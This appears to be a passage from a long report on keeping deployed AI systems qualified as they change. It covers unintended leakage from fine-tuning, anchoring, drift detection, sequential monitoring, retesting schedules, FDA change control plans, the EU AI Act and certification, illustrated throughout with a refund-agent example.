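Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of six models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using several kinds of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct editing of facts. Most of the test inputs came from a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in 11 domains. The table gives results for three narrow updates to two of the models. Two updates taught medical and legal questions, and the "policy" update taught a rule that science and technology news belongs under "Business".

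| Model and update | Leakage | Containment | Net change in accuracy outside | Outside decisions that switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points | 7.7% |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points | 7.4% |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points | 18.0% |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 points | 12.6% |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 points | 11.8% |
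| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 points | 23.7% |

Across the medical, legal and policy updates of this kind, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. Chance variation explains little of the change outside it. When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with its questions grouped differently for processing, fewer than 1% of decisions changed.

An average score would have revealed the policy updates, but not the medical and legal ones. The medical and legal updates changed accuracy outside the region by at most 1.3 points, even though 7–13% of decisions there switched between right and wrong. In the first row, about 44 of every 1,000 decisions outside the region went from wrong to right, 33 from right to wrong, and 22 from one wrong answer to another. Average accuracy therefore rose by only 11 per 1,000, the difference between the first two numbers.

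This reshuffling matters to the refund firm because it uses the trial to decide which requests go to clerks. If the agent used to fail mainly on partial refunds and now fails on exchanges, the clerks will be checking the wrong requests. The failures can also change in severity. For example, the agent might have refused a valid $30 claim before and now wrongly pays $300. The firm could ignore the reshuffling if every failure cost $200 and it cared only about its overall failure rate.

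The leakage is hard to predict from a description of the update. A language model that judged whether each question fell within the update's purpose predicted which outside decisions would change only about as well as chance. How strongly the old model had preferred its answer was a much better predictor. For the medical and legal updates, near-ties changed 50–60% of the time, while the most clear-cut decisions changed less than 0.5% of the time.

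There is a mathematical reason for this. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the old model's two most likely options differ in probability by *g*, an update can change the decision only if

KL divergence ≥ *g*²/2

A gap of 0.1 requires a divergence of at least 0.005, and a gap of 0.8 requires at least 0.32, or 64 times as much. Across the 256 variants, average divergence on outside questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage.

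### The remedy that worked

Most of the usual remedies don't directly limit this divergence on outside questions. Usama and Qadir tried training for less time, shrinking the finished update, replaying the old model's answers and penalising large changes on the training questions. For the policy update, these methods either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. For example, shrinking the update to a quarter of its size cut its effect from about 83 points to between 36 and 45.

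The method that worked, called anchoring, adds a second term to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence from the old model on anchor questions

The anchor questions don't need correct answers, but they must have the same format as the questions the model will receive. The weight β sets how strongly training favours the old behaviour. At a weight of 1, leakage fell from 21.8% to 1.6% for Qwen's policy update, with the intended change intact, and from 9.9% to 3.3% for its medical update. With a suitable weight, all six updates in the table were certified as having leakage below 5%, and the results held on questions Usama and Qadir had held out.

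Anchoring removed part of Qwen's small medical gain, and it did not bring a third model, Mistral, to the 5% standard in most attempts. A low average can also hide a badly affected group, as in Wiesbrock's train example. One anchored update that edited facts had a leakage of only 5.3% on Qwen but changed about nine in ten decisions on questions about related facts.

Small unintended changes also add up over a series of updates. After four ordinary updates, 19% of Qwen's decisions and 41% of Llama's had changed outside all the declared regions. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. The guaranteed limit on total drift is the sum of the limits for each update. At 5% per update, it reaches 100% and becomes meaningless after about 20 updates, or about three weeks for a system that updates itself every day.

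### Why open-ended chat could not pass

Usama and Qadir also tried the test on 2,000 open-ended chat prompts, using another language model to judge whether the substance of each response had changed. Regrouping the prompts, without changing the models, changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. Tiny numerical differences can change one word, which can then change the words after it. The test can't certify an update at 5% or even 10% leakage if the unchanged model would fail it.

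The ordinary updates visibly changed 40–51% of responses. With anchoring, the figure fell to 23–40%, which in most cases was close to the effect of a tiny random change to the model. Nobody checked the judging model against human readers, so these percentages are rough.

The refund firm can avoid most of this problem by comparing the agent's decisions instead of its wording. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. It warns that this measure misses changes within a type. If the old agent pays $30 and the new one pays $300, both outcomes are of the same type, so the firm should treat the amount as part of the decision.

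The firm probably can't apply anchoring to a rented model, but it can still measure leakage. To do this, it needs the old version's decisions on a set of requests, and it should save those decisions in case the supplier withdraws that version. It should also run the old version twice on the same requests to find out how often the agent's decisions change between runs.

### Detecting that the system has changed

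Changes can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody monitors for them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

Using the hourly "x" test to look for such changes would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for hourly tests on 100 exam questions. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, it requires the probabilities behind each reply, which only 23% of the endpoints on a large gateway supplied.

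The 2026 method needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts where the two most likely first tokens of the reply are almost tied. A tiny change to the model can break the tie and noticeably shift the mix of replies. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones.

These tests don't require a set of correct answers, but they can't show whether a change is harmful. A firm that stopped its agent at every alarm would make many unnecessary stops, so it should respond to an alarm by rerunning its own test cases. Tests of the supplier's model also can't detect changes in the firm's prompt, documents or customers.

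### Detecting that failures have increased

To find out whether the failure rate has risen, clerks have to grade a random sample of the agent's work. As in a trial before release, an ordinary statistical test is unreliable if the firm keeps rerunning it as results come in. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly certified 33% of bad updates when they reran it after every five samples.

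Wald's sequential test remains valid under constant checking, and a version of it that only raises alarms works like a series of bets. Suppose the firm qualified the agent at a failure rate of 0.5% and wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. It starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and, after each graded request, multiplies the stake by

2%/0.5% = 4 if the agent failed

98%/99.5% ≈ 0.985 if it succeeded

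If the failure rate is still 0.5% or lower, the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The firm can therefore check the stake after every request and raise the alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs.

The average number of graded requests before a true alarm is roughly

ln(20)/KL divergence between the new and old failure rates

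The table applies this to the refund agent under three assumptions: clerks grade 100 of its 2,000 weekly requests, at a cost of $333 a week; the drift begins when the test does; and the firm has chosen the bet to suit the new rate.

| Failure rate rises from 0.5% to | Graded requests needed | Time until the alarm | Cost of the extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,540 | 15 weeks | $31,000 |
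| 2% | 233 | 2.3 weeks | $14,000 |
| 5% | 42 | 3 days | $7,600 |

The smallest drift costs the most because it takes the longest to detect. Grading 400 requests a week would cut the detection times and losses to a quarter. For the rise to 1%, this would save about $23,000 in failures and add about $1,000 a week in grading costs for four weeks. But the firm would also pay for the extra grading in weeks when nothing was wrong.

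A long record of good performance can delay the alarm further. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which covers models that adapt while in use, both track average performance since monitoring began. If the refund agent fails 0.5% of the time for 26 weeks and 2% afterwards, its average failure rate takes another 13 weeks to reach 1%.

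The firm can restart the test every quarter so that old successes don't mask new failures. Four tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, could produce at least one false alarm in 19% of years. Lowering the chance to 1.25% per quarter keeps the yearly risk within 5%, but detecting a rise in the failure rate to 2% then takes about 340 graded requests instead of 233.

The guarantee also depends on failures not clustering. Three failures in quick succession multiply the stake by 64, enough to set off the alarm, even if one slow database caused all three. Pan and colleagues warn that this kind of dependence undermines standard methods for detecting change. For this test, the firm could count all failures from the same outage as one event, while still recording the full cost of each failure.

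## Requalifying a system that keeps changing

Monitoring can show the refund firm that its agent has suddenly got worse, but a slow decline may cost money for months before it sets off an alarm. The firm can also retest the agent at regular intervals, which have to be short enough to limit the losses and long enough to keep the cost of testing reasonable.

### How often to retest

Suppose that drift costs nothing just after a retest, and that the weekly loss then grows by *g* dollars each week. If a retest costs *K* and restores the agent to its starting level, retesting every *t* weeks has an average weekly cost of

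K/t + gt/2

The first term is the cost of testing and the second is the loss from drift. The total is lowest when they are equal:

t = √(2K/g)

If the refund agent's failure rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, it fails 0.2 more times each week than the week before, so *g* is $40. With *K* at $10,000, the best interval is about 22 weeks.

| Retest every | Testing, per week | Drift, per week | Total, per week |
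|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $2,500 | $80 | $2,580 |
| 13 weeks | $769 | $260 | $1,029 |
| 22 weeks | $455 | $440 | $895 |
| 52 weeks | $192 | $1,040 | $1,232 |

The firm needs only a rough estimate of the drift. If the agent gets worse twice as fast as expected, the best interval is 16 weeks, but a firm that retests every 22 weeks pays less than 6% more than the minimum. Counting the $100 that each failure costs the customer shortens the best interval from 22 weeks to about 18. A fixed limit on the failure rate can shorten it further. An agent that starts at 0.9% would reach a 1% limit in ten weeks, so the firm would have to retest by then even if the formula gives a longer interval.

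The weakest assumption is that a retest returns the failure rate to its starting level. By week 22, the rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.72%, so a test of 1,000 requests would find about seven failures instead of five. Chance could easily explain that difference, and a firm that made repairs only after a clearly bad result would usually leave the drift uncorrected. The schedule is worthwhile only if staff look for the cause of every failure and repair what they can, even when the agent passes, and *K* has to include that work.

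### When a change should trigger a test

The formula doesn't suit sudden changes, such as a new model or a rewritten prompt. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of causing one extra failure per hundred requests, and nobody would notice for eight weeks. The agent would handle 16,000 requests in that time, so the expected loss is

10% × 16,000 × 1% × $200 = $3,200

A $2,000 test that would certainly catch the problem is worth buying, but a full $10,000 retest is not. The cheaper test pays for itself if the chance of the problem is above about 6%, and the full retest does if that chance is above about 31%.

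At $10 a case, $2,000 buys 200 cases. If the firm drew them at random, it would expect one failure from the old version and three from the worse one, which is too small a difference to rely on. But if all the extra failures affected partial refunds, which make up 10% of requests, the failure rate for partial refunds would rise from 4% to 14%. Testing 200 partial refunds would then produce about 28 failures instead of eight.

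Updates often change decisions far from their intended target, so it is hard to know where to look. The firm can search more widely by giving the new version 2,000 saved requests and checking only the decisions that differ from the old version's. The computing would cost $880. If 5% of the decisions differed, a clerk could check those 100 for $333, bringing the total to about $1,200. If the new version failed on one more request per hundred, the clerk would find about 20 more decisions that had become wrong than had become right. This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make, or problems with kinds of request that the saved set doesn't include.

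Srivastava proposes deciding in advance which evidence each change affects. Every test record lists the parts of the system it depends on and how critical each one is. The effect of a change then depends on its size:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

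In an invented example, a refund agent gets a major model update. The evidence that it cannot complete refunds above its limit becomes invalid, and the firm must retest the protection of customer data. A person reviews the evidence from a monitoring drill. A test of how quickly staff detect problems remains valid because it doesn't depend on the model. Evidence that needs a retest can support the current release until a deadline, but the firm cannot use it to give the agent more authority.

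This saves work, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The instruction to write less reduced Claude Code's quality by 3%, yet it might have counted as only a patch to the prompt. Srivastava also concedes that the rules don't account for many small patches adding up. The firm could use the table to decide which controls to retest, while still comparing old and new decisions after every change to the prompt or model.

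Triggers also work only if the firm learns about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update a model outside the system owner's control, which is partly why the firm needs scheduled tests.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical AI before the manufacturer makes them. The agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change generally requires a new submission, unless the FDA reviewed that change along with the original device as part of a predetermined change control plan.

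The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
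- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.

A manufacturer that follows the protocol can release a listed change without another submission. If the new version misses a pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer must not release that change under the plan.

In the 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose an update passes if it detects at most two percentage points fewer cases of a disease than the version before it. Five updates could each pass and together lose ten points. Applying the two-point margin to the original device limits the total loss to two points.

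Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the FDA's hypothetical examples of where a plan stops applying. Four of them are:

| Device | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies | Predicting instability before it begins |
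| Skin-lesion analysis | Using more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version directly to patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges correct answers by a different method from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

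In the ventilator example, the FDA has approved the change itself, but the manufacturer can no longer rely on the plan if it alters the test. Not following a plan can also make the device illegal to sell. A plan cannot extend a device beyond its intended use, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission. The FDA will consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, but recommends clear limits on them.

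Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues suggest that this may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. But plans are optional, the FDA issued its first final guidance on them only in December 2024, and a manufacturer that expects no significant changes doesn't need one.

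Use of these plans has grown since then. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. The devices' public summaries gave no details of continuous monitoring and no level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital cannot check this before it buys a device.

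These studies count plans and assess their documentation, so they don't show whether the updated devices work better. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. The developers used each patient's data in no more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse for particular groups of patients.

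The refund firm could write a similar plan. The plan might allow new prompt wording and newer versions of the same supplier's model, provided the new version passes the $1,200 comparison and a set of hostile tests. Adding a language, a payment tool or a higher refund limit would require a new qualification.

### Changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also lets providers plan for some changes. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not require a new one.

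*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this advance description must be. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so a manufacturer that has to follow both laws may need to judge the same update in two ways.

The Act's exception could be much looser than the FDA's plan. An FDA reviewer has to approve the plan, but a company that sells hiring software under the AI Act assesses its own product, so it would both write and approve its list of permitted changes. An entry such as "improvements to accuracy" might then cover almost any update. Authorities have not yet had to interpret the exception, because the duties for high-risk systems have not started.

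A strict interpretation would also be expensive. BSI advertises a price of at least €1,088 for changing a certificate, so a provider that did this every week would pay about €57,000 a year in fees, excluding the cost of any assessment work. That gives the provider a reason to delay useful repairs. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting a provider repair an urgent safety fault first and submit the evidence soon afterwards.

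### How much old evidence still counts

After a change, the firm could keep all its old evidence, discard it or count part of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much to count using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs.

In one example, a self-driving car has operated safely in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer with the same software. The tests consist of scenarios, short sequences of traffic events. Difficult conditions make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. The aim is to show that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in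 1,000.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. The table shows why the number is so low, using one unfavourable set of probabilities that fits all the assessor's beliefs. "Safe" means at most one failure in 10,000 scenarios, and "unsafe" means slightly more than one in 1,000, except that in the second row the car fails very often in winter.

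| Possibility | Probability before testing | After 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both seasons | 70% | 82% |
| Safe only in summer | 10% | 0% |
| Safe only in winter | 10% | 13% |
| Unsafe in both seasons | 10% | 5% |

The winter record raises confidence that the car is safe in summer by only two percentage points, from 80% to 82%. It makes the last possibility less likely, but it also raises the chance that the car is safe only in winter, and more winter driving can't rule that out. About 160 summer scenarios without a failure would raise confidence by the same amount. That number of scenarios is close to the published figure of 120.

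The published confidence levels appear too high. For a car that has also completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 84.4% confidence without the winter record and 89.9% with it. The probabilities in the table give about 83% and 85%. The published levels are worst-case figures, so they cannot be higher than the result for any set of probabilities that fits the stated beliefs, including the set in the table.

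The 90% belief is also a matter of judgement. Summer has fewer difficult conditions, which supports the belief but doesn't establish the number, and it may bring hazards that nobody listed. The example changes only the surroundings; Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. It would be harder to justify 90% confidence that a new AI model is no worse than the old one, since newer models often do worse on some tests.

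This method is most useful where new evidence is expensive or dangerous to collect, as it is on public roads. It also requires a record without failures, so the refund firm could apply it to the control that protects customer data but not to the agent's ordinary mistakes. Even for that control, 120 new test cases would cost only $1,200 at $10 each, so the firm would do better to run them than to argue about how much evidence its old tests still provide.

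### Certificates that expire or lapse

A certificate can expire on a fixed date or when the system changes materially. A fixed date limits the harm from unnoticed changes. Suppose a supplier makes unannounced changes at random, at an average of 0.86 a year, the rate Chauvin and colleagues estimated for online models. The system then has a 58% chance of changing at least once before a one-year certificate expires, compared with 19% for a 90-day certificate.

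Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. They also suggest that auditors examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings and model behaviour continuously. This costs less than repeating the whole audit after every update.

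A firm can sometimes keep a system running after its certificate lapses. If the refund agent's certificate lapsed because of a small change to the prompt, the firm could keep the agent running at its current scale for two weeks while retesting it. If the change affected the payment limit, the firm should hand all refunds back to the clerks at once, since a day without the limit could cost more than the agent earns in a year. The firm should decide which response applies to each kind of change before a lapse occurs, when it has less reason to make an exception.

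### What security certification shows about frequent updates

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, has faced this problem for years. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of how these evaluations fail, explains that a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a company updates its product weekly and the evaluation takes six months, the certified version will be about 26 releases old when the certificate arrives.

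A rule that requires customers to use the certified version of a product can make them less safe. The certificate may not cover a version with a new security update, and customers who skip the update may continue to run software with a known weakness. Common Criteria has a procedure for extending certificates to minor updates, but Patel argues that it is too slow to keep up with attackers.

Configurations change as well. An administrator may enable an old encryption method for one customer, or alter a setting to investigate a fault and forget to change it back. Nothing alerts the buyer that the certificate no longer applies. Patel's most practical suggestion is a command that reports whether a product is still in its certified configuration. The refund firm could similarly compare its prompt, tools, permissions and policy documents with the qualified versions every morning, although it could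 not fully check a rented model this way.

Patel's review draws on public records and the author's experience as an evaluator in one laboratory. It explains how failures happen but does not measure how often. Even so, the difficulty with updates would affect any scheme that certifies a fixed version, because it follows from the design of the certificate.

Another problem with AI is that there is no complete list of what a trained model might do, so an evaluator can't test its behaviours one by one, as they could a list of encryption methods. Even if Common Criteria evaluations were faster, it would still be unclear which behaviours an AI certificate should cover.

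### Certifying a version, a process or a range of behaviour

Certifying a version supports the most precise claim, because the assessor tests exactly what the customer will use. It works well for parts that rarely change, such as the refund firm's payment limit, but badly for a model or prompt that changes every week, since the firm would have to keep using an old version or lose the certificate.

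Patel considers two alternatives for software that changes constantly and thinks neither is ready for use. One is to certify the process that produces the updates and test a sample of them. Suppose an assessor tests a random five of a company's 52 weekly releases. If a fifth of all releases are bad, the assessor has about a 67% chance of finding at least one. If only one release is bad, the assessor has about a 10% chance of testing it. Sampling can therefore expose a poor process, but it gives customers little protection from a single bad update.

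The other option is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. This suits AI agents well if the core contains the controls that prevent the worst harm. The refund firm's payment system can enforce the same limit whichever model requests the payment, so the old test of that limit remains useful when the model changes. The firm still has to check that the new version cannot issue money by another route.

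For the changing part, the firm could approve a range of behaviour. Any new version could go live if, in testing, its failure rate was below 1%, it made no more costly mistakes than the original, and it passed the hostile tests. The FDA's plans are similar, but they also restrict what the manufacturer may change and how. That restriction is useful because two versions with the same test results can still behave differently on requests the tests left out.

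Checking the range also costs money at each release. If the firm used only the $1,200 comparison, checking weekly updates would cost about $63,000 a year, well over half of the $100,000 that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate earns. Checking monthly updates would cost about $15,000. The firm should therefore group routine changes and release urgent repairs separately, although a larger group makes it harder to find which change caused a new fault.

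An approved range can't reliably cover failures too rare to appear in the tests. A new model might keep the overall failure rate at 0.5% but become ten times as likely to make a mistake that previously occurred once in a million requests. The firm therefore still needs controls outside the model, and should requalify them in full whenever they change.
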